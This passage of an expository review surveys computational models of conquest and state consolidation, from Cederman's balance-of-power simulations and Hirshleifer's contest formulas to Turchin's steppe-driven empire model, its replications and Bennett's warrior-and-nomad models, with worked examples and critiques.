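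OrgForms measures how states are organized, and Cederman and Girardin don't report how the number of states changed. Easier control over distance could affect that number too, because a capital that bypasses its lords collects more revenue, and revenue in OrgForms determines which states can conquer others. Qin's administrative reforms gave it such a head start over its rivals. OrgForms can't show the effect of a head start, because every ruler's reach improves at the same rate. Cederman and Girardin suggested letting states copy the organization of successful rivals, which would presumably shorten any lead.

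## How the balance between attack and defense changes the outcome, 1994 to 2011

A conqueror can gain an advantage through better administration, as Qin did, or through better ways of attacking. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued in 1981 that military innovations lead to conquest by both routes. Some make it easier for a state to extend its rule, and others favor offense over defense. Cederman built an experiment on the second idea, and cites Gilpin's view that Napoleon's methods of war gave offense a clear advantage and led to the political consolidation of Europe.

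Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, give two earlier examples. Japan was split into hundreds of independent domains for over a century because warlords found it hard to conquer and hold large territories. Late in the sixteenth century, three successive leaders reorganized their armies, adopted new weapons and brought the country under one government. In China, better siege technology and military organization preceded Qin's final campaign, which took only nine years.

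Neither case isolates the effect of easier attack. Qin also taxed and conscripted far more heavily than its rivals, so its victory fits both of Gilpin's routes. In a simulation, a modeler can make attack easier while holding taxation constant.

"Easier attack" can refer to either of two quantities, each of which can change without the other. The offense-defense balance is how much superiority an attacker needs to win or to find attack worthwhile. Decisiveness is how much a given advantage in force raises the chance of victory, whichever side attacks.

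### Contest formulas

Economists describe fights with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' forces into a chance of winning. In the version that Jack Hirshleifer used, side 1 wins with probability

F<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> / (F<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> + F<sub>2</sub><sup>m</sup>),

where F is force and m is decisiveness. If m is zero, force makes no difference and every fight is a coin toss. If m is very large, the stronger side nearly always wins.

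| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with 10% more force | Chance of winning with twice the force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The differences compound over a series of wars. A conqueror that has to beat nine rivals in turn, each time with twice the rival's force, succeeds about 3 percent of the time when m is 1 and 76 percent of the time when m is 5.

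The formula treats attackers and defenders alike. To add an offense-defense balance, a modeler can multiply the attacker's force by a constant. If walls and terrain halve that force, an attacker with 2.2 times the defender's troops has an effective lead of only 10 percent and wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1 and 62 percent at m = 5. The battles in Cederman's 2001 model follow this formula, with strong defense (the attacker needs a superiority of 2.2 to 1 for even odds) and high decisiveness (10 in each period of fighting).

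Other modelers make the odds depend on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio. Under the ratio formula, 100 units against 50 has the same odds as 10 against 5. Under a difference formula, if a lead of 5 units gives a 62 percent chance of winning, a lead of 50 gives more than 99 percent. If all states grow at the same rate, wars therefore become more decisive over time under a difference formula, even though the states' relative strengths stay the same.

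### When anarchy can last

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argued that rivals who can seize one another's resources continue to coexist under anarchy only if fighting is not too decisive and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. The book version (Hirshleifer 2009) applies this idea to states, Chicago gangs during Prohibition and male elephant seals. If anarchy breaks down, the rivals may end up in a hierarchy or in what he called amorphy, where nobody holds territory. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves around too much to defend.

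Decisiveness, m, can determine whether one side's lead grows or shrinks. Suppose the formula gives each side's share of a fixed stock of resources, instead of its chance of winning everything, and both sides spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. If one side starts with twice as much as the other, the ratio between them after one round is 2 to the power m. When m is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.41, then 1.19, then 1.09, and the two sides move toward equality. When m is 2, it rises to 4, then 16, then 256. The dividing line is m = 1, where the ratio stays at 2.

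Below that line, the rivals may still be too poor to survive. Each has to divide its resources between producing and fighting, and in the long run the ratio of their shares equals the ratio of the fractions they spend on fighting, raised to the power m/(1 − m). A side that devotes 10 percent more to fighting than its rival ends up with 1.1 times as much when m is 0.5, but with about 2.4 times as much when m is 0.9. Higher decisiveness therefore pushes everyone to spend more on weapons. If N equal rivals each choose the fraction f that maximizes their own long-run income, the result is

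f / (1 − f) = m / (1 − m) × (N − 1) / N.

The table applies this to a stock of 200 units in which each rival needs an income of at least 20.

| Decisiveness (m) | Share spent on fighting, two rivals | Income of each, two rivals | Most rivals that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 89 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 33 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 18 | Fewer than 2 |

At m = 0.9 the division of resources is still stable, but two rivals would spend so much on fighting that neither could live on the rest.

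In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) replaced Hirshleifer's unified actors with groups whose members face a collective action problem, and found that anarchy can then last even when decisiveness is above one. This is probably because members leave the fighting to one another, so the groups arm less. As in Hirshleifer's model, higher decisiveness reduces the number of groups that can coexist and makes their balance easier to upset, while more groups can coexist when fighting requires more resources.

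The threshold of one also depends on how much is at stake in each round. In Hirshleifer's model, the rivals redivide everything they own every round. A state that can lose only one province in a war has time to recover, even if the battle for that province is very decisive.

### Stronger defense and a single empire

In Cederman's early model, from *Emergent Polarity* and his 1997 book, stronger defense and defensive alliances both made it more likely that one power would take over. Gilpin's expectation implies the opposite, that stronger defense should preserve more states.

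Some states in the program are predators, which attack a neighbor when they have a large enough advantage, and the rest fight only if attacked. Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer (2019) rewrote the program from Cederman's original code. Their paper, *Meta-Analysis of Social Models*, gives the standard attack ratio as 3 to 1 and the map size as 10 by 10 squares, though David Lazer's review of the book describes a 20 by 20 map. Defense becomes stronger when predators need a greater advantage to attack or to win.

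When two or more states feel threatened by the same predator, they automatically become allies for as long as the threat lasts, and each must help any member that is attacked. The predator compares its own resources with the alliance's total, so it attacks less often.

According to Lazer, these protections slow the growth of every predator, but they also help the first one that reaches a critical size, because they have kept its potential rivals small. Suppose all squares yield the same on average and taxes don't decline with distance. At a threshold of 3 to 1, a one-square state can attack only after very lucky harvests. But if it absorbs two neighbors, it has three times the average resources of each one-square state around it and no longer needs luck. At a threshold of 1.5 to 1, many states grow early, and the first to reach three squares will probably have neighbors with two or three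 squares.

Stronger defense makes a single power more likely only if it delays rivals more than it slows the leader. If an empire needs 50 periods after takeoff to conquer the rest of the map, and a rival empire has a 2 percent chance per period of taking off elsewhere, the leader has a 36 percent chance of finishing before any rival appears. If stronger defense cuts the chance of a rival to 0.2 percent per period, the leader's chance rises to 90 percent. But if it also slows the leader's conquests tenfold, to 500 periods, that chance falls back to about 37 percent. It is plausible that stronger defense delays rivals more than it slows the leader in a world of tiny states, since an empire of ten squares can overwhelm a one-square neighbor at either threshold.

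The finding that stronger defense helps one empire take over is much less plausible in a world that already has several great powers, because stronger defense protects the empire's rivals. An empire of five squares can't attack a neighbor with two if it needs three times the resources, but it can if it needs only one and a half times. Lazer raised this as the main limit on the finding and suggested that Cederman check whether it still held in the simulated worlds where a few great powers had emerged. He also asked whether natural and ethnic boundaries would stop an empire before it took over. Cederman tested a version in which larger states extract less from each unit of territory, but the balance-of-power model has no mountains or ethnic groups.

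Lazer also pointed to a less obvious assumption. A state's resources are the sum of independent random harvests, so they fluctuate proportionally less as the state grows. With 16 squares, the typical fluctuation is a quarter as large as with one. Chance therefore rarely tips the balance between two large neighboring empires, though it often does so between two small states. This may affect how many empires survive, although nobody chose it as a theory of international politics.

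Cederman noticed a similar effect of defense when he tuned the 2001 model. If he set the threshold for attack too high, states competed less with one another, so fewer emerged from the opening phase. He got usable systems at thresholds of 2.0, 2.2, 2.5 and 3.0. This effect somewhat supports the earlier finding, though it comes from the same modeler and a closely related program.

Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer used the rewritten program to test consolidation more broadly, running 110 random combinations of settings ten times each. In about 75 percent of the simulations, the number of states hardly fell. They suggest that when there are many predators, provinces change hands repeatedly without larger states forming. However, the 75 percent reflects the range of settings they drew from. In 15 of the 23 combinations they list, a single fight takes more resources from each side than the average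 harvest brings in, and in one it takes 34 times as much. Conquest is bound to stall under many such settings. They varied all the settings at once and did not report the effect of stronger defense separately, so Cederman's most surprising result still needs an independent test.

### A technology that makes attack easier

In a 2001 experiment, Cederman changed the balance between attack and defense partway through a run. Once the system had settled at 66 states, he introduced an innovation that lowered the thresholds for attacking and for winning by 10 percent. Each state had a 0.001 chance of adopting it per period, whatever its neighbors did.

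A 10 percent change sounds small, but Cederman's formulas are steep around the threshold.

| Local superiority | Chance of attacking, before and after | Chance of winning in a given period, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 1 | 0.004% → 0.8% | 12% → 28% |
| 1.9 to 1 | 0.07% → 11% | 19% → 40% |
| 2.0 to 1 | 0.8% → 62% | 28% → 53% |
| 2.2 to 1 | 50% → 99.5% | 50% → 74% |

A peaceful state with five neighbors considers each of them about once in five periods. With a superiority of 1.8 to 1 over one of them, it attacks that neighbor about once in 110,000 periods without the innovation and about once in 600 with it. The innovation therefore makes war likely on borders that would have been safe for the whole run.

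By period 760, roughly a quarter of the states should have had the innovation, and some of them surrounded a state that lacked it. Fighting broke out in period 770. By period 809, the surrounded state and one of the adopters around it were gone, and some larger states that had not yet adopted the innovation had joined the fighting and gained land. Early adoption didn't guarantee survival, because an adopter that goes to war exposes its other borders.

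By period 10,000, six states were left, all with the innovation. Of the 21 wars whose sizes Cederman lists, the three largest account for 83 percent of the fighting, counting each pair of states at war for one period as one unit. When he repeated the experiment with different shocks, the slope relating the size of wars to their frequency was −0.75 for a 5 percent shock and −0.41 for a 15 percent shock, so larger shocks made big wars relatively more common.

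The fall from 66 states to six fits Gilpin's expectation, but some decline would probably have happened without the innovation. Cederman's states can't secede, and a border where one side has a 1.9 to 1 advantage is insecure over 10,000 periods even at the old threshold. The results cover shocks of 5, 10 and 15 percent but don't include a run without a shock, which would show how much of the fall the innovation caused.

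The experiment also combines an easier attack with a long diffusion lag, the time between one actor gaining a technology and its rivals gaining it. At an adoption rate of 0.001, any two states adopt the innovation about 1,000 periods apart on average, and the last of 66 states would get it after about 4,800 periods. Gilpin stressed that such advantages are often short-lived because rivals copy them. At an adoption rate of 0.1, the average gap would be only about ten periods, so an early adopter would have little time to use its advantage. Yet consolidation might continue, because every state is easier to conquer once its neighbors have the innovation, even if it has the innovation itself. Cederman could have separated the two effects by giving the innovation to all states at once.

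He acknowledged that his threshold stays low forever after it drops, whereas real states develop better defenses in response to better attacks. If the threshold returned to 2.2 after a few hundred periods, most of the later wars might not happen, but states would keep the territory they had already conquered.

### States that overrate themselves

In the 2011 model by Johnson and colleagues, overconfident states tend to win out. Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor when it judges its chances, but sees its neighbors' resources accurately. A state with a factor of 2 will attack a neighbor almost twice as strong as itself, though the outcome of the fight depends on actual resources.

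The median factor started at 1, so the population as a whole was unbiased, and then rose among the survivors. In one sample run, the states that came to predominate overestimated their resources about fourfold. Johnson and colleagues attribute part of this to a lottery effect, in which a state that fights more wars has more chances of an early winning streak.

To check that the result didn't depend on one set of numbers, they varied five settings:

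- the size of the grid
- whether the map had edges or wrapped around
- the initial number of states (10, 50 or 100)
- the spread of confidence
- decisiveness, which they set at 3, 5 or 7

That makes 162 combinations, and they ran each one 50 times. In every combination, the typical survivor was overconfident, and most of the runs ended with a single state. Most of the older conquest models were run far fewer times, and removing the map's edges answers a standard criticism of grid models.

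The smallest decisiveness value in the runs was 3, so they do not show what happens when decisiveness is low. The formula uses the attacker's share of the committed resources, so its values aren't strictly comparable with Hirshleifer's m. Still, universal empire appeared about as often as one would expect from his argument if modest advantages often bring victory. The only loss from war in these runs was the territory that changed hands. When Johnson and colleagues added a penalty for fighting, overconfidence brought less advantage.

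They also varied how likely victory must be before a state attacks. Underconfident states do best when states attack even against the odds, because they avoid the worst gambles. If states wait until the odds are well in their favor, overconfident ones do even better than before, because they take good chances that others pass up. Fixing the attack threshold for all states, as Cederman did in the opening phase of his 2001 runs, leaves out this kind of selection.

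### Whether easier attack means fewer states

Bressler and colleagues' model produces a simpler result than Cederman's because it has only two states. They proved that as the advantage shifts from defense to offense, the two states go from always staying at peace to always fighting. War eliminates the loser, so easier attack leads directly to consolidation. Cederman's reversal cannot arise with only two states because it depended on a strong defense holding back the growth of a third.

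In the two-state model, unlike most of the simulations, the burden of staying armed can be a reason for war. Suppose each state has an income of 1 per period and values each future period at 90 percent of the one before. The disputed issues are worth 0.2 per period and the loser's territory 0.5, while war costs the winner 0.1 per period forever. If both states spend 10 percent of their income on arms, peace is worth 10 to each of them and a war with even odds about 8.2. If deterrence requires them to spend 40 percent, peace is worth only 7 and the war about 7.9. War is then the better choice at the same odds, because the winner will never need an army again.

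Bressler and colleagues found that states can be worst off when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to prevent war and any wars are long and destructive. A larger offensive advantage can make states better off on average by producing a quick war that ends the rivalry. Bressler and colleagues add that a strong defense is better still, and that a voluntary union would bring the same benefit as the quick war without the fighting.

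Easier attack probably speeds up consolidation among states that are already large, as in Cederman's 2001 experiment. Among many tiny states, it may instead help several powers grow large enough to check one another. The offense-defense balance is important, but I would not call it decisive, because even the direction of its effect depends on the starting map. Other settings can matter as much. In EARTH, doubling the cost of war raised the chance of persistence by about 21 percentage points. In Cederman's 2003 model, giving capitals a longer reach eliminated most of the states, even though attackers still needed the same local superiority.

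### Measuring the balance in history

To apply these results to real states, a researcher has to know whether attack was easy or hard at a given time, and scholars disagree about what that means. Bressler and colleagues list definitions based on how easily states conquer territory, whether the available weapons suit attackers or defenders, what resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the relative cost of the two sides' forces. Scholars also disagree about whether the concept applies to single campaigns or only to whole wars, and whether to give it one value for an entire era or a separate value for each pair of states.

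Different definitions of the balance between attack and defense can give different answers for the same war. German tanks in the Second World War favored the attacker when they raced ahead in independent divisions, but much less when an army tied them to the speed of its infantry. The balance was the same in both cases if it depends only on technology, but different if it also includes doctrine. Water raises a similar problem, because an army that can easily overrun a neighbor by land may be unable to cross a strait.

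How often attackers win depends on which wars states choose to start, as well as on the balance between attack and defense. Suppose neither attack nor defense has an advantage (m is 1), and cautious states attack only when they have three times their opponent's force. Attackers will win 75 percent of their wars. If an innovation then doubles every attacker's effective force, and states respond by attacking opponents of equal strength, attackers will win only 67 percent. A historian who looked only at victories would conclude that attack had become harder. Johnson and colleagues cite estimates that initiators have lost a quarter to a half of the wars they started since 1500, and a majority since 1945. Those figures could mean that defense has grown stronger, or that governments have become worse at choosing their wars.

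Leaders have also often misjudged the balance, usually by overrating the offense. Japan invaded Korea in 1592, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, all expecting quick victories, but each war lasted years. A researcher needs to know the actual balance to predict conquests, but may need to know what leaders believed about it to predict attacks.

Defenders of the concept have replied with different definitions. Keir Lieber favors restricting it to technology, which an observer can examine before a war begins, though this leaves out geography. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's forces, and apply it to whole wars. Apart from the amount of arms, Bressler and colleagues include everything that affects an attacker's chances, even nationalism and psychology.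 Their definition fits easily into a contest formula, but it covers so many influences that a researcher could hardly estimate the balance without looking at who won.

Cederman argues more modestly that sudden shifts toward the offense must still have large effects on a system, though he accepts that critics have damaged offense-defense theory as an explanation of particular wars. His argument is reasonable for changes as big as Napoleon's but harder to apply to smaller ones, because a 10 percent shift in his own model is enough to make safe borders dangerous, and historians cannot measure the balance that precisely.

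## Turchin's model of empires and military technology, and its tests, 2003 to 2026

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, used approximate dates for the arrival of chariots and cavalry in different regions to predict where large states should have formed. He argued that these states grow where conflict between societies is most intense, because only outside pressure keeps large populations cooperating when cooperation requires sacrifice.

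### Cohesion at the frontier

Turchin first simulated the idea in his book *Historical Dynamics* (2003). He took the term asabiya, for a group's solidarity, from the fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Khaldun. *Model 12*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the simulation, gives the rules. Each square of a grid holds one group, with an asabiya (S) between 0 and 1. If the group has a neighbor across an imperial border, S rises each generation by 0.2 × S × (1 − S). Otherwise, S falls by 10 percent. A group that starts at 0.1 passes 0.5 after 12 generations on a frontier, but loses half its asabiya within seven generations in the interior.

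A group's power in war is its empire's area times the empire's average asabiya, reduced by the group's distance from the center. Growth makes an empire stronger at first, but it also leaves more groups far from any frontier. In a square empire of 4 by 4 groups, 75 percent are on the border, while at 20 by 20 only 19 percent are. Average asabiya therefore falls, and when it drops below 0.003 the empire dissolves into separate groups. An empire that conquered the whole map would have no frontier, so even with an average asabiya of 0.5 at the moment of victory, it would dissolve after 49 generations.

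*Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (Bennett, 2016) describes how new empires formed for some parameter values. Small groups bordering a threatening empire first absorbed weaker groups on their other side. That made them strong enough to conquer the empire, which had weakened in the meantime.

### Chiefs who die and villages that leave

*Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, published in 2010 by Turchin, Sergey Gavrilets and David Anderson, models tribute and rebellion instead of asabiya. The model has 37 to 91 villages on a hexagonal map. A conquered village pays 10 to 30 percent of its resources to the village above it. A chief considers attacking only the weakest neighbor. A subordinate village secedes if it expects to beat the chief's army, and when a paramount chief dies, a random number of villages leave without a fight.

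Gavrilets and his co-authors ran all 486 combinations of six parameters for 1,000 simulated years each. Two parameters accounted for most of the variation in the size of the largest polity (a polity is anything from an independent village to an empire). They were decisiveness, set at 1 or 2 in a formula like Hirshleifer's, and the chief's expected time in power, set at 5, 10 or 20 years. A single polity sometimes took every village, but only when decisiveness was 2, and it never held them all for more than 35 percent of a run.

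### The 2013 model

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, moved from an abstract grid to a map of Africa and Eurasia, divided into squares they describe as 100 km wide. Each farming square starts as an independent polity. Deserts and steppe have no polities, and farming spreads to new squares on a schedule taken from history.

Every farming square has two lists of traits, each of which is either present or absent. One list contains military technologies, such as chariots and cavalry. The other contains costly institutions that help millions of strangers cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy or a religion that several peoples share. Turchin and colleagues call these ultrasocial traits. The model then repeats six processes:

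1. **Diffusion.** Squares next to the steppe begin with all the military technologies, which spread from neighbor to neighbor. No square ever loses one.
2. **Attack.** Each square on a political border picks a direction at random and may attack the polity there.
3. **Battle.** The attacker wins with a probability of (P<sub>A</sub> − P<sub>D</sub>) / (P<sub>A</sub> + P<sub>D</sub>), where P is each side's power. If the defender is at least as strong, the attack fails.
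4. **Absorption.** The winner takes the square and may also impose its own list of ultrasocial traits there. This is more likely if the attacker has many military technologies and less likely in mountains.
5. **Decay.** Squares occasionally gain an ultrasocial trait by chance, but lose them far more often.
6. **Break-up.** A polity can dissolve into single squares. The chance rises with its size and falls with its average number of ultrasocial traits.

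In the model, a polity's power is 1 plus a constant times the total number of ultrasocial traits in all its squares, and mountains add to a defender's power. A hundred squares without these traits are therefore no stronger than a single square without them. The battle formula also favors the defender, because an attacker needs three times the defender's power for even odds.

Military technology in this model makes the winner's institutions more likely to replace the loser's after a conquest. A conqueror without it absorbs squares that keep their old traits, so its average falls as it grows and it becomes more likely to break up. The technology doesn't help anyone win a battle, whereas in Cederman's experiment a spreading innovation made attack easier.

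The institutions also stay common only because of war. If a square had a 0.1 percent chance of gaining each institution per step and a 2 percent chance of losing it, only about 5 percent of the institutions would be present at any time without war. Polities with more institutions win more battles, and thorough conquest copies their institutions faster than squares lose them.

### Imperial density

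To compare the model with history, Turchin and colleagues used atlases to map every polity larger than about 100,000 square kilometers, at 100-year intervals from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. A square's imperial density is how often it lay inside one of these polities. They calculated imperial density for three 1,000-year eras and compared it with the average of 20 runs of the model.

The table gives the share of the variation in imperial density that each version of the model explained.

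| Version | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 56% | 65% | 47% | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 31% | 46% | 35% | 48% |
| Technology doesn't affect the copying of institutions | 8% | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| Technology starts in random places | 3% | 11% | 0% | 17% |

In the full model, large states appear first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and North China, and later in western Europe, northern India and South China. This is roughly the historical order.

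The full model has 12 parameters and predicts 7,941 values, one for each of 2,647 farming squares in each of three eras. Neighboring squares usually belong to the same states, so the number of independent observations is much smaller, which makes the test less demanding. Still, Turchin and colleagues got a fit of about 50 percent or better over a broad range of parameter values, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of values.

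Imperial density is a poor measure of how many states share a region. Every square has the maximum density whether one empire rules the whole region or three large states divide it among them. A model could therefore match the density map perfectly and still predict the wrong degree of consolidation.

### An independent rebuild

Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rewrote the program from scratch. Their version explained 66, 66 and 49 percent of the variation in the three eras, at least as much as the original. They included deserts in this calculation, which may account for some of the agreement, because no polity in the model can hold a desert square.

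An earlier version of their paper, *Simulating Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019), lists places where Turchin's code departed from the published description. In the code, a square tried to pass on technology only when it also tried to attack, and always in the same direction. The parameter for the maximum chance of copying was 2 instead of 1, which makes copying certain on flat land once an attacker has half the technologies. Madge and colleagues followed the code, so their success confirms the program's behavior more than the 2013 paper's description of it.

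They then compared the model with evidence that Turchin and colleagues hadn't used. It did best on city populations, which they spread over nearby squares and compared with the imperial density each square had accumulated by then. The fit was above 50 percent in every period tested and reached 75 percent for 1400 to 1500 CE. This is encouraging, though rich farmland could produce both large cities and large states even if the model's account of institutions were wrong.

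The model was worse at predicting battles. Over the whole map, simulated attacks matched recorded battles poorly. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, had many simulated attacks but few battles in the data, which came from Wikipedia. When Madge and colleagues looked only at Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, the fit was typically between 10 and 40 percent.

Individual simulated empires didn't resemble real ones. In the area of the Roman Empire, the simulated maps for 100 and 300 CE showed mostly small polities, many of them a single square. This is because each polity has at least a 5 percent chance of breaking up in every two-year step, so at most about 8 percent would last a century. The model's imperial density comes from a succession of short-lived empires in the right places.

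### States that look before they attack

The most damaging test changed how states choose their targets. In the original model, a square attacks in a random direction, even if the polity there is much stronger. Madge and colleagues instead made the chance of choosing a neighbor inversely proportional to its power.

Suppose an attacker with a power of 9 has three neighbors with powers of 1, 4 and 20. If it chooses its target at random, the attack succeeds 39 percent of the time. Under the new rule, it picks the weakest neighbor 77 percent of the time, and its chance of success rises to 69 percent.

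With this rule, large polities quickly spread to nearly all the available land, including regions with few of them in the historical record. The fit fell to 22, 39 and 26 percent in the three eras. The steppe also stopped mattering, since the results were very similar when Madge and colleagues scattered the military technologies at random.

Some of the lost fit may come from parameter values that Turchin and colleagues had chosen for random attacks, but those values are less likely to explain the change in the steppe's role. In the original model, conquest is so inefficient that only polities with strong institutions can grow large, and they need military technology to spread those institutions. If states can choose weak targets, they can grow large without strong institutions or military technology. Rulers do misjudge their neighbors' strength, but they are unlikely to have ignored it altogether.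 In the 2010 model, chiefs attack only their weakest neighbor, and most of the other conquest models also let states compare strengths before they attack.

### Warriors, nomads and civil wars

Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, objected that the 2013 model produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states and did not reproduce the sharp rise in the size of empires after 600 BCE. His own model represents people instead of abstract traits. Farmers feed a small class of warriors, and land inside a state supports three times as many people as land outside one. Conquering stateless land therefore makes room for more warriors, who can conquer more land.

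Distance limits how far states can expand, because an army far from its base needs supply officers, who need supplies themselves. The key parameter is how many warriors one supply officer can support per 100 km. By the formula in Bennett's 2016 version of the model, a state with a value of 1.1 can use about 4 percent of its strength 500 km from its base, and one with a value of 2.1 can use about 14 percent. At 1,000 km the figures are 0.2 and 2 percent. Because the proportional gain grows with distance, doubling this efficiency matters most to states that are already large.

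In the model, nomads drive the rise in military efficiency. Tribes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invent cavalry in 1000 BCE, and it takes 500 years to spread across the steppe. Tribes with cavalry extort farming states within 200 km. Once the states within a tribe's reach have about 6 million people, tribes can form a confederation that reaches 550 km. A farming state that faces a more efficient rival, nomadic or not, gradually improves its own army, and its neighbors then have to do the same.

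States in this model can also split in civil wars. When a state can't expand, its warriors keep multiplying until there are too many for the land to support in the style they expect. Bennett sets a civil war to start when any region reaches 85 percent of its limit, and the state then splits into two rivals, each with its own base. The idea comes from structural-demographic theory, which explains political crises by population growth and competition among elites.

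The number of warriors grows by at most 1.35 percent a year. It takes about 470 years to rise from 1 percent of its limit to 85 percent, but only about 190 if it starts at 30 percent. This is consistent with Bennett's finding that isolated first states would last around 500 years and their successors around 200.

Over 32 runs, the model explained 73 percent of the variation in where large polities were between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. This isn't strictly comparable with the 2013 model's 65 percent, because Bennett counted nomadic confederations as well as farming states. He also set many inputs by hand, including where and when the first states arise, when new land becomes farmable, and when camels make desert transport efficient. He chose the threshold of 6 million people partly because it made the first confederation appear at about the right date.

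### What happens without the nomads

Bennett's counterfactual simulations are more informative about consolidation than the model's fit to the historical record. In the runs without nomads, states still filled the farmland, but slowly, and no very large ones appeared.

He then let every state improve its army at the same rate, in proportion to the population of the whole map, until military efficiency had doubled after 3,000 years. States grew fairly large and filled the map, but they were about equal in strength and none could dominate the others.

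This improvement was both slow and equal, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of slowness from that of equality. Bennett's 2016 model had tried a sudden doubling for all states in 700 BCE, and several of the largest historical empires also failed to appear. But that version lacked efficient desert transport, which he later found was necessary for the Persian-sized states of southwest Asia. Even so, the two experiments together are decent evidence that an uneven advantage matters more for very large empires than the general level of technology.

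To grow into a large empire, a state with a military advantage also needs weakly defended land to expand into. When Bennett moved the invention of cavalry to the eastern steppe in the simulation, cavalry reached southwest Asia late. By then many small states had filled that region, and none of them grew into a large empire, even under pressure from nomads. East Asia still had plenty of weakly defended land, so one state could expand into it and then overpower its rivals.

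The model fails most clearly for the period after 500 CE. It predicts a few very large states in Europe and in southern and western Asia, but these regions actually had many smaller ones. Bennett concludes that some other process must have kept Europe divided, and researchers have since used geographical simulations of Europe and China to look for it.

### Why one empire doesn't win for good

Many states persist in these models because empires break up, and a universal empire is especially likely to do so. The balance of power can't be the reason, since no state in the models joins an alliance against the strongest.

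In the 2013 model, an empire's chance of breaking up rises linearly with its size. If each square adds 0.1 percentage points per two-year step, 100 squares add 10 points, and an empire of 1,000 squares is certain to dissolve within one step unless its institutions reduce the risk. Institutions can offset only a limited amount of risk, because the list of institutional traits has a fixed length. An empire of 500 squares that dissolves splits at once into 500 independent polities.

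In Bennett's simulation, empires that collapse from within split in two, so a universal empire would become a system of two states. This would happen before long, because the empire would have no land left to conquer while its warriors kept multiplying. About 30 percent of all states in his runs ended in internal collapse, and the rest were conquered. But the largest empires all collapsed from within, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them.

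These outcomes follow from rules that the modelers chose, so the models can't establish that large empires must always fall apart. In the 2010 model, the chief's expected time in power explained 56 percent of the variation in how long large chiefdoms lasted, far more than any other parameter. A polity with no succession crises would therefore avoid one of the main causes of breakup in these models. The 2010 model assumes that any rebellious province can already govern itself, which makes secession easier than it is in a state with specialized administration.

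### Whether the steppe builds the answer in

Turchin and colleagues place the military technology at the edge of the steppe, and their historical maps show that large states were most common near the steppe. The model may therefore match the maps only because of where they placed the technology.

Turchin and colleagues point out that the fit nearly disappears when the technology starts in random places, so the shape of the map can't explain it. This is true, but it also confirms that the fit depends mostly on the starting place. Their better defense is that they chose the starting place from the history of horse warfare, not from the location of empires. If so, the match reflects a real connection between horse warfare and empires. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) later used spatial statistics to test rival explanations in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, and found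 that the two factors in the title predicted where large societies formed.

The harder question is whether costly institutions explain the connection, and the fit can't answer it, because quite different models do about as well:

| Approach | What makes states large | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Regression in the 2013 paper | Nothing simulated; it uses distance from the steppe, years of farming and elevation | 42% |
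| Bennett's 2016 model | Warriors and civil wars, without nomads | 60% |
| 2013 model | Institutions that spread through war | 65% |
| Bennett's 2022 model | Warriors, civil wars and pressure from nomads | 73% |

The 2016 model has no steppe frontier, yet it comes close to the 2013 result. It does have its own geographical advantage, because Bennett placed the first states where they arose historically, such as Egypt and northern China. Still, if models with and without the steppe can both explain around 60 percent of the variation, imperial density is too coarse a measure to distinguish between them. I put more weight on the test with selective attacks, because it tested the mechanism directly and the mechanism performed poorly.

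### Where the debate stands

Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in the field that Turchin named in 2003. Researchers in cliodynamics try to turn theories of history into mathematical models and test them against data. Turchin wrote or co-wrote 44 of the works. Thirty-five are on structural-demographic theory, the basis of the civil wars in Bennett's model, and only two of these were written to test it. Independent checks like the one by Madge and colleagues are therefore valuable.

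Missing data has already caused one serious failure in this field. A 2019 study in *Nature* claimed that complex societies appeared before moralizing gods did. Critics showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the study had treated them as evidence that moralizing gods were absent. The study was retracted in 2021. It used Seshat, a databank of past societies, while the 2013 empire model used atlases, but a region with poor records can also look empty of large states on an atlas map.

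The debate shifted to causes in 2026, when the archaeologist Gary Feinman, the economist Oded Galor and Nikolay Kradin, who studies the origins of states, responded to Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation*. They disputed the conclusions that Turchin and his collaborators draw from comparing many societies. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, the general worry is that finding a recurring pattern across societies doesn't establish the mechanism that produced it.

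It would help to test the empire model outside Africa and Eurasia. Turchin and colleagues planned to extend their work to the Americas, where the Inca built a large empire without horses. The Inca don't refute the model, because Turchin and colleagues never claimed that intense warfare required horses. But they would have to identify what took the place of cavalry there before looking at where the large states were, and then run the model without adjusting its other parameters.

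## Why simulated Europe stays divided and simulated China unites, 1996 to 2026

After 500 CE, Europe had far more states than Bennett's model predicts. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts 37 European states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. China proper, the farming region south of the Great Wall, is only slightly larger than western Europe, yet it repeatedly came under a single ruler.

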